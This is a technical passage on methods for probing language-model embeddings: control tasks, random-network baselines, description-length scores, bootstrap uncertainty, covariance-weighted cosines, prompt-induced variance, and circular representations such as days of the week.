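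The control task resembles the earlier example in which a coin flip determines each name's gender and the same names occur in training and test. Shuffling the tags among all the words in the collection would instead give "queen" different tags in different places, so the probe would have no fixed tag to memorize for each word.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
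| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, with weights of rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on real tags and 21.6 points on random ones. The extra capacity therefore goes almost entirely into memorization, and the probe's 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also memorizes a good deal, as expected with about 46,000 weights. The last two probes compress each embedding to 10 numbers before choosing a tag, which makes memorizing harder but hardly affects accuracy on real tags. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably help.

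Two layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that a probe can use a word's identity as a shortcut to its part of speech.

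Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have taken this shortcut, not that it did. A more direct remedy is to hold out whole words, as with the names. Accuracy on the control task then falls to chance, and any remaining accuracy on the real tags can't come from memorizing individual words.

For the same reason, we learn little about a probe's abilities by training it on random labels if every test example is new. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes a probe that combines the embeddings of many tokens to predict which answer DeepSeek-R1 will give to a multiple-choice question. It was right 88% of the time, against 32% for a linear probe and 28% for the same kind of probe trained on random labels. If the random labels were independent for each question, even a capable probe couldn't do much better on new questions than the 25% expected by chance. The 28% is then evidence that the evaluation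 is sound, but it doesn't rule out that the probe could work out some of the answers itself.

### Embeddings contain no more information than the text

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between what the embeddings contain and what the probe learns. They defined probing as an attempt to measure mutual information, I, which is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. Let y be the label, x the text and h(x) its embeddings. If different texts always get different embeddings, it is possible in principle to recover the text from them, and

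$$I(y;x)\;\ge\; I(y;h(x))\;\ge\; I\big(y;h^{-1}(h(x))\big)=I(y;x).$$

Both inequalities hold because processing data can't add information to it. Since the chain begins and ends with the same quantity, the embeddings contain exactly as much information about the label as the text does. On this view, simple probes have no advantage, and a researcher should use the most accurate probe available because any weaker one underestimates the information.

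The proof doesn't assume trained weights, so it also applies to a random network that gives different texts different embeddings. We therefore can't use the amount of information in an embedding to judge what a model has learned. Training can, however, change how easily a probe extracts that information. For example, an embedding could be one long decimal number whose digits encode the text. It would contain all the information in the text, but a linear probe couldn't read much from it. The claim that a concept is linearly represented is about ease of extraction, so the theorem doesn't refute it. Pimentel and colleagues recommended that future work define ease of extraction more precisely.

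Pimentel and colleagues also objected to how Hewitt and Liang built their control tasks. A control task gives a word such as "love" the same tag in every sentence, which removes the ambiguity that makes real tagging difficult. The best solution is a lookup table that returns a word's tag from the training data and guesses the most common tag for new words. If 3% of the words in the test set are new and the guess is right for 13% of those, the table scores 97.4%. Selectivity rewards probes that are bad at memorizing tags, and Pimentel and colleagues asked why memorization should count against a probe when knowing a language involves so much of it. Memorization is harmless if the aim is to tag words, but if the aim is to show that the model has learned parts of speech, it is a rival explanation for the probe's score.

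Their alternative is to compare embeddings with vectors that represent a word without its context. In English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. A probe on the embeddings of BERT, a language model from Google, reduced it to 0.23 bits, and a probe on fastText, which has one fixed vector per word, reduced it to 0.39 bits. The context in BERT's embeddings thus removed another 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText in only 5 of 11 languages. For the grammatical relation between two words, which depends more on context, BERT did better in all 11, by at most 12%.

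In the other six languages, BERT appeared to contain slightly less information than fastText. That is impossible in theory, because BERT's embedding determines the word, and therefore its fastText embedding. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 deep probes for each comparison and kept the best, but even these could not extract all the information from limited data. In practice, their method therefore also measures how easily a probe can extract the information.

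### Control tasks depend on the model too

Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting*, using GPT-2 and a copy of it with random weights. They compared two ordinary probes with a method in which GPT-2 outputs the tag and training adjusts only 200 vectors placed in front of the text.

| Method | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Random tags, random GPT-2 |
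|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% | 35.8% |

The probe's accuracy on random tags was much lower for the untrained network than for GPT-2, so this accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. To memorize a word's tag, a probe must first identify the word, and GPT-2's training made this easier.

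The two baselines also rank the methods differently. Prompting has the lowest selectivity, which suggests that most of its accuracy comes from the prompt learning the task. But on the random network, prompting barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), which suggests that the prompt learns almost nothing by itself. Selectivity measures how much better the real labels fit the embeddings than arbitrary labels do, and the random-network baseline measures how much of the accuracy depends on the network's training, so neither alone measures "what the probe learned".

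### The cost of sending the labels

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needs far more training data. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a score that takes this difference into account. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the embeddings of some texts, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe and it gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is almost 0 bits when the probe is confident and right, 1 bit when p is 1/2, and many bits when the probe is confident and wrong.

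Bob doesn't have a trained probe at the start, so Alice sends the labels in blocks. The first block goes without any help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block. The total is the *online codelength*,

$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}}\log_2 p_i(y_j\mid h_j),$$

where K is the number of possible labels, S is the number of blocks, tᵢ is the number of labels sent by the end of block i, and pᵢ is the probe trained on those labels.

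For example, take 16 texts, each labelled "female" or "male", and two sets of embeddings for them. Model A has a clear gender direction, while in model B the probe has to learn the gender of many words separately. After training on all 16 texts, both probes get 99% of new texts right. These are the probabilities they gave the correct labels along the way:

| Labels sent | Trained on | Probability, A | Bits, A | Probability, B | Bits, B |
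|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | nothing | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 3–4 | 2 labels | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 5–8 | 4 labels | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 9–16 | 8 labels | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 2.6 |
| Total | | | 2.7 | | 9.5 |

Without a probe, the labels would take 16 bits to send. Accuracy is the same for both models, but B's code is more than three times as long because its probe was slow to learn. Voita and Titov also tried a *variational code*, in which Alice first sends a description of the probe's weights, which counts toward the code's length. The two codes gave similar results, so needing many examples and needing a complicated probe seem to reflect the same weakness in the embeddings.

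Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers. On ELMo's lowest layer, which gives each word a fixed vector, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). This makes sense because a word always gets the same random tag, while its real tag can depend on the sentence. But the online codelength was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Across ten different probes on this layer, accuracy was misleading for eight, while the codelength was always shorter for the real tags.

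Codelength still doesn't show whether training created the regularity. Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version whose weights above the lowest layer were all random. On a larger set of tagged sentences, the code was 462 kilobits with the fixed word vectors, 294 after a random layer, and 192 after ELMo's trained first layer. The random layer shortened the code by about three-fifths as much as the trained layer did. It mixes the vectors of neighbouring words into each embedding, and a probe can learn to use that context.

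### Dead salmon

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that probing and other standard methods can produce plausible-looking explanations of what an untrained network computes. Their example is a BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing about films or English, run on 300 IMDb film reviews. The title refers to a similar failure in neuroscience, where researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions.

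The problem also affects sparse autoencoders. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that these autoencoders often get similar quality scores on trained and random versions of the same language models.

In an appendix, Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison into a formal test. It follows the procedure for shuffled labels, but instead of shuffling the labels, the researcher gives a network of the same architecture new random weights each time. The researcher then computes that network's embeddings of the same texts and repeats the whole analysis. The p-value comes from the same formula, so 20 random networks are enough to get below 0.05. The researcher needs to retune the ridge penalty for each network, because random networks can produce embeddings of a very different magnitude, and a penalty tuned to the trained network could put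 them at a disadvantage.

The test considerably changed the results Méloux and colleagues got from probes on the trained BERT. For sentiment, no layer did significantly better than the random networks, and for parts of speech, only the middle layers did. BERT may still represent sentiment, because a test on 300 reviews can miss a modest improvement. Even if each review serves as a test example once, the accuracy has a standard error of up to 3 percentage points.

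They also tested the claim that language models contain a map of the world, using Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset of places and ridge probes on Pythia-160M, a small language model. Here they kept the trained token embeddings and randomized only the layers above them, 20 times. The embeddings alone predicted coordinates about 100 standard deviations better than guessing. Passing them through random layers lowered the R², to about 0.38 at the last layer. The trained network's final layers predicted coordinates better than the random ones by about 25 standard deviations.

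Both numbers are measured in standard deviations of the null distribution, so they can be large even when the gain in R² is small. If the random networks had an average R² of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.004, a trained network with an R² of 0.48 would be 25 standard deviations above them. Méloux and colleagues describe the improvement over the random layers as slight. In this small model, most of the geographic information the probe recovers comes from the vectors for pieces of place names. The larger models that Gurnee and Tegmark studied may add more, since a 160-million-parameter model can store few facts about individual towns.

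If random networks of the same architecture are much alike, we should expect a narrow null distribution. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) compared which inputs lie close together in the embeddings of different vision models. Two random copies of the same architecture had an average overlap of 0.83, where 1 would mean identical neighbourhoods, while trained and random versions had an overlap of 0.19. A random network's embeddings are therefore very different from a trained one's, but the architecture still gives them a definite geometry, from which a probe may be able to predict the labels.

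Beating this baseline shows that training made the concept easier to decode, but not why. Training may have produced a representation of the concept, or it may have made individual words easier to recognize, as it did in GPT-2. A control task on the same embeddings can help distinguish these explanations.

### Randomizing less than everything

The baseline score depends on which weights the researcher randomizes. With all of GPT-2's weights randomized, logistic regression identified 38.8% of parts of speech correctly, compared with 89.6% for the trained model. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and ran an untrained network on top of them. A linear probe on that network reached 96.3%, 0.3 points below ELMo's second layer. The two baselines come from different models and probes, but much of the gap between them is probably due to the information about part of speech already in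 the trained word vectors.

Méloux and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a randomization that fits the question. Resetting all the weights tests whether the architecture and the input are enough to produce the score. Keeping the token vectors and resetting everything above them tests whether the information was already in those vectors. Resetting a single block of layers tests whether the result depends on what that block learned. None of this requires retraining, and computing the new embeddings takes one pass through the network.

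Probing partly trained versions of a model can help show when a concept became decodable. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) applies the same kind of linear probe to successive versions of a language model. It reports that a simpler type of moral distinction and one that depends on how words combine became decodable 4,000 training steps apart. For the type that depends on how words combine, the probe also had to beat a word-count classifier by at least 10 percentage points.

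If the probe includes trainable parts of the network, the baseline must include them too. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) tested whether frozen layers can identify who did what to whom. It trained the token vectors as well as the output weights, so it trained the same parts in a network with random layers. This baseline matters because a network with random layers can still solve some tasks once its token vectors are trained. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), networks in which only the input and output token vectors were trained solved four algorithmic tasks perfectly, including modular addition.

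A random rotation changes every coordinate of an embedding but keeps all lengths and angles. This makes it a useful null for claims about single coordinates, such as "coordinate 512 encodes gender". If a coordinate of the rotated embeddings predicts gender equally well, the original coordinate isn't special.

For a ridge probe that can use all the coordinates, the same test is useless. Let Q be a rotation matrix, so that QQᵀ = I, and replace the embeddings X with XQ. The new weights are

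$$w'=(Q^\top X^\top XQ+\lambda I)^{-1}Q^\top X^\top y=Q^\top(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y=Q^\top w .$$

The probe's weights rotate with the embeddings. A held-out embedding h becomes Qᵀh, and its prediction is still (Qᵀh)·(Qᵀw) = h·w. Every "random" score therefore equals the real one, and the p-value is 1 whether or not the model represents the concept. The score can change only if the probe depends on particular coordinates, for example if the researcher restricts it to a few of them or standardizes each one separately after the rotation.

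For each baseline, the table gives the explanation that becomes less plausible if the real score is clearly better than the baseline's. For the control task, "better" can mean higher accuracy or a shorter code.

| Baseline | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The score is due to chance, or to the search for the best layer or penalty |
| Control task with one random label per word | The probe could learn any labels for these words equally well |
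| Fixed word vectors, such as fastText | The word alone predicts the label, and its context adds nothing |
| Network with all weights random | The architecture and the input are enough, without any training |
| Random layers above trained token vectors | The information was already in the token vectors, and the layers only passed it on or mixed it |
| One block of layers reset | The result doesn't depend on what that block learned |
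| Earlier version from the same training run | The concept was already equally decodable at that stage |
| Randomly rotated embeddings | Any other set of axes would do as well (only for claims about particular coordinates) |

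## How uncertain are the probe's score and direction?

A probe may beat an untrained network by three percentage points only because of the particular 200 texts in the test set. The score would change with other test texts, and training on other texts would produce a different probe with a different direction. The bootstrap estimates this variation by repeatedly sampling from the existing dataset with replacement. The resulting interval covers only variation in what the researcher resamples, which can be test items, training items, whole templates or prompts.

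### One probe, or the procedure behind it

Suppose a probe gets 160 of 200 test items right. To see how precisely this measures the accuracy of that one probe, keep it fixed and resample the test items:

1. Draw 200 items with replacement from the 200 test items. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the probe's accuracy on the drawn items.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the accuracies.

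For an average such as accuracy, the formula 0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/200) gives nearly the same interval as the bootstrap, 74.5% to 85.5%. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) considers the bootstrap unnecessary in such simple cases. It is more useful for AUROC and R², which are not averages over items.

This interval is enough for someone who wants to use that particular probe as a detector. But the claim that gender is decodable at layer 16 isn't about one weight vector, so the training data must vary too. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to do this:

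1. Draw n items with replacement from all n labelled items, and count how often each one appears.
2. Split the original items, not the drawn copies, into a training set and a test set.
3. Fit the probe with each training item's error multiplied by its count, and score it on the test items with their counts as weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for several splits and average the scores.
5. Repeat everything for about 400 draws. The standard deviation of the averages estimates the standard error of the cross-validated score.

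The average in step 4 still contains some noise from the random splits. Cai and colleagues estimate the variance of this noise and subtract it, so 20 splits per draw are enough. They also enlarge the training set somewhat, because a draw contains only about 63% of the original items.

The texts need to be split into folds before copies are drawn, because otherwise copies of the same text can end up in both training and test. With five folds, 80% of the copies go into training, so a test item has on average 0.8 other copies there. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.8), or 55%. If labels were assigned by coin flip, a probe that memorizes its training examples would get these items right and half of the others by luck, for a score of about 78%. In a simulation with 90 examples and ordinary linear regression, Cai and colleagues found that splitting after drawing made the estimated error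 too low by 0.80 standard deviations. The same precaution is needed for the inner folds used to choose the ridge penalty.

*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) uses a simpler method, training on the drawn items and testing only on items that were never drawn. This also avoids leakage, but the probe is trained on fewer distinct examples, so its scores tend to be slightly too low.

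Cross-validation gives little information about the particular probe a researcher ends up with. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that, for least-squares regression, the method estimates the average error over many training sets more accurately than the error of the model fitted to the researcher's own training set. In Cai and colleagues' simulation, the cross-validation estimate and the fitted model's error were almost unrelated across datasets. A researcher who plans to use one specific probe should therefore test it on new items.

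### Overlapping folds and paired comparisons

The scores from the ten folds are not independent. Any two of the training sets share eight-ninths of their items, and every item is in the test set once and in the training set nine times, so an unusual text can affect all ten scores. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 examples with 1,000 features, which is not far from a typical probing dataset. Intervals that treated the 90 test errors as independent missed the true error 31% of the time instead of the intended 10%. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss it only 10% of the time.

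*Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (Bayle, Janson and colleagues, 2020) proved that valid intervals are possible in large samples if the learning algorithm is stable, meaning roughly that changing one training example hardly changes the predictions. Bates and colleagues caution that this may fail with small samples or many dimensions, so the guarantee is of limited use for a probe with 4,096 weights and a few hundred texts. Repeating cross-validation with new folds doesn't solve the problem, because it adds predictions but no new items. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) therefore keeps all predictions for the same item together when resampling.

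A comparison of two layers is more precise when both are scored on the same draw of items. Suppose layer 12 gets 160 of 200 items right and layer 16 gets 168. Both are right on 156 items, layer 12 alone on 4, and layer 16 alone on 12. If we treat the two accuracies as independent, the difference is 4 points, give or take 7.5. Computing the difference item by item reduces the margin to 3.9 points, because items that are easy or hard for both layers cancel out. Miller recommends this paired analysis whenever two models answer the same questions. For a claim about the procedure, both layers also need the same training draw in every refit.

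### Two hundred items from twenty templates

All of this assumes independent items. Suppose the 200 items come from 20 templates with ten items each, and that some templates are harder for the probe than others. Let σ² be the variance of a single item's score and ρ the intraclass correlation, which is the correlation between the scores of two items from the same template. Items from different templates are uncorrelated. The variance of the sum of n scores is then n variances plus, for each item, its covariance with the m − 1 other items from its template. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

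$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{n\sigma^2+n(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3 it is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 200 items give about as much information as 200/3.7 ≈ 54 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √3.7 ≈ 1.92, from 2.8 to 5.4 points.

| Test set, 80% accuracy, ρ = 0.3 | 95% interval |
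|---|---|
| 200 templates, 1 item each | 74.5–85.5% |
| 100 templates, 2 items each | 73.7–86.3% |
| 20 templates, 10 items each | 69.3–90.7% |
| 20 templates, 1,000 items each | 70.4–89.6% |

Using a hundred times as many items from the same templates barely reduces the uncertainty, because most of it comes from the researcher's choice of templates. A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Miller compared standard errors with and without clustering for several language-model tests. For MGSM, which has 250 maths questions in ten languages, accounting for clusters made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which corresponds to a correlation ρ of about 0.28. For DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, accounting for clusters made it 3.05 times as large.

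The formula uses a single ρ and equal group sizes. Miller's version adds up the observed products of errors within each group, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that it stays correct when some groups are more uniform than others. A bootstrap can account for the grouping by drawing whole templates with all their items. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with questions, drawing each one with all its paraphrases.

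As with shuffled labels, the researcher must repeat, for each draw, every step that uses the data, including standardization and the choice of penalty. In *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*, Chen (2026) compared embeddings of Wikipedia articles about the same concept in 20 languages, relative to a baseline from neutral concepts such as colours and numbers. Each concept appears in up to 190 language pairs, so Chen resampled concepts rather than pairs and recomputed the baseline for every draw.

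### How far does the direction move?

A precise score doesn't guarantee a precise direction. To measure the direction's stability, we can compute it separately from two random halves of the data and take the cosine between the results. For the mean difference, we can even predict this split-half cosine. Take n texts per class in d dimensions, and let δ be the distance between the true class means, measured in within-class standard deviations of a single coordinate. Each half has n/2 texts per class, so each coordinate of its mean difference has noise of variance 4/n. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it cancels on average in their dot product but not in their squared lengths:

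$$\mathbb E[\cos]\approx\frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2+4d/n}=\frac{1}{1+4/\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{n\delta^2}{d}.$$

In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) checked this formula in simulations and found errors of at most 0.0015. With 4,096 dimensions, 100 texts per class and δ = 6.4, κ is 1 and the expected cosine between the two halves' directions is 0.2. If the noise is Gaussian and equal in all directions, each half's direction has an AUROC of about 0.98 on new texts. Two estimates of the same direction can therefore be 78 degrees apart and still both detect the concept almost perfectly.

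Noise also lowers the cosine between the estimated directions of two concepts. The standard correction, which *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applies to correlations, first converts each concept's split-half cosine c into the reliability of the full estimate, 2c/(1 + c). It then divides the observed cosine by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If c is 0.2 for both concepts, both reliabilities are ⅓, and an observed cosine of 0.25 becomes 0.75. The correction assumes that the errors in the two estimates are independent, which can be false when the estimates share texts. *Measured or Real?* (2026) also warns that the correction fails when a reliability is close to zero. A more cautious option is to report the split-half cosines as a ceiling next to the observed cosine, as *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*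 (2026) does.

Many researchers instead use a bootstrap, refitting the direction on resampled data and taking its cosine with the direction from the full data. This cosine is harder to interpret because both directions come from the same texts. If the classes don't differ at all, the mean difference is pure noise, with squared length N. Resampling adds about as much noise again, so the refitted vector has a squared length of about 2N, and its dot product with the original is about N. The cosine is then N/√(N × 2N) ≈ 0.71, even though the classes don't differ.

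*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports 200 such refits for probes of moral concepts. The mean cosine was 0.74–0.80 in the early layers and above 0.80 in later ones. The paper counts directions above 0.80 as stable. If its probes behave like mean differences, a cosine of 0.80 between refit and original corresponds to only about 0.66 between the original and the true direction. The paper's caution about its early layers is therefore justified, and its threshold for stability is rather low.

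The split-half cosine, which compares directions computed from two halves of the data, can help show whether a small change in direction exceeds sampling noise. Varshney used it to test whether compressing a model changes its refusal direction, the mean difference between harmful and harmless requests. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, these two classes are so far apart that 256 requests per class gave split-half cosines of 0.98–0.99. Varshney then compressed the model's weights and recomputed the direction from 89 requests per class. With 8 bits per weight, its cosine with the original direction was 0.9999. With 4 bits, it was 0.965, while the split-half cosine within the compressed model was 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Although 0.965 is close to 1, the drop from 0.980 was more than twice that standard deviation, so Varshney concluded that the direction had rotated.

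In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) studied classifiers that separate a fixed set of concept examples, such as striped images, from N random ones. They proved that the variance of the classifier's weights falls roughly as 1/N, and confirmed this on image, text and tabular data. But their result treats the concept examples as fixed. A typical image concept has about 50 examples, and adding more random images doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from which 50 the researcher collected.

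Some scores that depend on the direction may not converge as N grows. One popular score is the share of inputs for which a small step along the direction makes a class more likely. If a step along the noise-free direction would have no effect on some inputs, noise in the estimated direction determines whether they count, however large N is.

A stable direction may still be the wrong one. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) reports median cosines near 1 over 100 refits for the directions it fits for chemical properties, but cautions that this stability doesn't rule out confounds.

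### Which cosine?

A cosine also depends on the inner product, and for probe weights the ordinary one can mislead in both directions. Suppose the embeddings have a variance of 100 in one coordinate and 0.01 in the other. Probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, although their outputs are almost identical. The opposite happens with the four texts about French and English women and men, where Σ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4). The filters (1, −0.6) and (1, −1.4) have an ordinary cosine of 0.92, but they make opposite errors in cancelling the language, and their outputs have a correlation of only 0.22. The cosine that measures agreement between outputs is

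$$\cos_\Sigma(u,v)=\frac{u^\top\Sigma v}{\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma u}\,\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}} .$$

*Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) uses this version to measure stability over five refits. The difference can be large in real models. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that its embeddings had fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. Probe weights in the remaining directions can vary widely with hardly any effect on the output.

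Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, tested how well the ordinary and covariance-weighted cosines between two truth probes predict one probe's AUROC on the other's dataset. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the covariance-weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC and the ordinary one 44%. They also note that comparing probe weights requires the covariance matrix Σ, whereas measuring distances between embeddings requires its inverse. Differences between mean embeddings therefore require the inverse too. This makes a reported cosine hard to interpret unless the researcher states the kind of vector, the matrix, and the data used to estimate that matrix.

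### Errors in the covariance

Whitened angles have a further source of error, because the covariance is itself an estimate. If Σ̂ is the estimate, then for small errors

$$u^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}v\;\approx\;u^\top\Sigma^{-1}v-u^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\hat\Sigma-\Sigma)\Sigma^{-1}v .$$

The inverse covariance appears twice in the error term, so estimation errors have the largest effect in low-variance directions. For example, the vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1) are perpendicular after whitening with variances 4 and 1. If we underestimate the second variance by 0.5, their whitened cosine becomes −0.33. The same error in the first variance makes the cosine 0.07.

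With many dimensions, the errors in the estimated covariance are systematic. If the true covariance is the identity and there are four examples per dimension, the estimated variances along the principal components range from about 0.25 to 2.25. Whitening with this estimate stretches some directions to about twice their length and shrinks others by about a third, when it should leave them all unchanged.

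Boudjemaa, Kalle and colleagues (2025), in *Whitening Spherical Gaussian Mixtures in the Large-Dimensional Regime*, calculated the effect on angles for clustered data. They used a form of whitening that should make the cluster averages exactly perpendicular. If two equally large clusters have averages of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart, and the noise variance is ¼ in every coordinate, their formula gives a whitened cosine of 0.15 instead of 0 with ten examples per dimension. Another dataset of the same size would give about the same wrong answer, so an interval can be narrow and still miss the true value.

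When there are few examples per dimension, the smallest estimated variances can be close to zero, and whitening then greatly inflates uninformative directions. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) therefore adjusts each estimated variance before whitening, a method called shrinkage. Shrinkage doesn't change the estimated principal components, so errors in those remain.

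A bootstrap draw from 5,000 texts contains only about 3,160 different ones, so in 4,096 dimensions its covariance matrix has no inverse, even if the full sample's matrix has one. The causal inner product largely avoids this problem because it computes its covariance matrix from the whole vocabulary, so its main sampling error comes from the short lists of word pairs used to estimate the concept's direction.

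### The prompt as a source of error

An interval over items is computed with every other choice in the measurement held fixed. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines one of those choices. Researchers have tried to measure whether language models recognize that they are being tested. They subtract the mean embedding of prompts that describe ordinary use from the mean embedding of prompts that announce a test, then score how well the resulting direction separates other examples of the two kinds. Two such studies had conflicting results on whether the score rises or falls with model size.

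Noël wrote six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary use, and combined them into 36 prompt pairs. The tasks inside the prompts were identical, so only the descriptions differed. For ten models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the directions compared as follows:

| Directions compared | Mean cosine |
|---|---|
| Same prompt pair, different halves of the tasks | 0.9995 |
| Different prompt pairs | 0.37 |

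Each direction was almost perfectly stable by the usual standard, split-half agreement. This is nearly automatic because the identical task text mostly cancels in the difference, and even a single task gave a direction with a cosine of 0.99 with the full one. Only 27% of the variance between directions was common to all prompt pairs, while 40% was specific to the description of the test and 32% to the description of ordinary use.

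The scores depended on the prompts too. Noël scored each direction on 400 examples by how far its AUROC was from 0.5 at the best layer. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 prompt pairs and negative for 15. Changing only the description of ordinary use moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82. Four models are very few for a correlation, but chance in the choice of examples doesn't explain the spread. When Noël recomputed these correlations on separate halves of the 400 examples, the two sets of 36 values correlated at 0.78. Both published results lie within this range, so the two studies may disagree only because they used different prompts.

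Prompts thus act like the templates in the earlier example, as a sampled factor with its own variance. Suppose we compare models using k prompts and n blocks of items. The reliability of the comparison is the share of the variance in average scores that is due to real differences between models:

$$\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_{mp}^2/k+\sigma_{mi}^2/n+\sigma_{res}^2/(kn)} .$$

Here σ²ₘ is the variance between models, σ²ₘₚ measures how differently the models respond to different prompts, σ²ₘᵢ measures how differently they respond to different items, and σ²ᵣₑₛ is the remaining variance. Adding items shrinks only the last two terms. With a single prompt pair, Noël estimated a reliability of 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it to only 0.021, while unlimited prompts with the same items would raise it to 0.54. If the models differ as much as the published scores suggest, about nine prompts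 would be enough to reach the conventional target of 0.80.

These numbers are rough because Noël chose the prompts to be varied, so they are not a random sample of what researchers would write, and because the main estimates come from only four models. In two other model families the reliability was higher, up to 0.26 for OLMo-2, but still far below 0.80. The more general finding, that responses to prompts varied more than responses to items, held in all three families.

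A researcher can include this uncertainty by writing several prompts, computing a direction from each, and resampling prompts as well as items. In a design like Noël's, the units to resample are the six descriptions of each kind, because the 36 pairs share descriptions. Treating the pairs as independent raised the estimated reliability of the full design from 0.26 to 0.63. With only six descriptions of each kind, the interval will be imprecise, so it is also worth reporting the score for every prompt.

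## Is the representation a line, or something curved or multi-dimensional?

A linear probe can beat every baseline and have a stable direction even if the concept doesn't lie along a single line. The probe only needs a flat boundary that separates the two classes of examples.

### Seven days on a circle

Suppose a model's embeddings of the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. The table gives the outputs of two linear probes for each day. The probe for "Wednesday" takes the dot product of the day's embedding with Wednesday's, and the other is a least-squares probe that estimates the day's number.

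| Day | Position | "Wednesday" probe | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday (1) | (1, 0) | −0.22 | 3.0 |
| Tuesday (2) | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.62 | 1.8 |
| Wednesday (3) | (−0.22, 0.97) | 1 | 2.2 |
| Thursday (4) | (−0.90, 0.43) | 0.62 | 4.0 |
| Friday (5) | (−0.90, −0.43) | −0.22 | 5.8 |
| Saturday (6) | (−0.22, −0.97) | −0.90 | 6.2 |
| Sunday (7) | (0.62, −0.78) | −0.90 | 5.0 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the first probe separates Wednesday from the other days. Every other day can be separated the same way, but each day's probe has a different direction. No single direction puts the days in order, because the position along any direction rises for part of the week and falls for the rest. The best linear estimate of the day's number places Monday after Wednesday and Sunday before Friday. It still has an R² of 0.66 on these seven points, so a fairly high R² doesn't show that the concept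 is represented as a line.

A linear probe with two outputs can recover the position on the circle exactly, so the circle is linearly represented if the definition allows more than one direction. It doesn't meet the stricter definition, which requires a single direction.

### Circles and a sphere in language models

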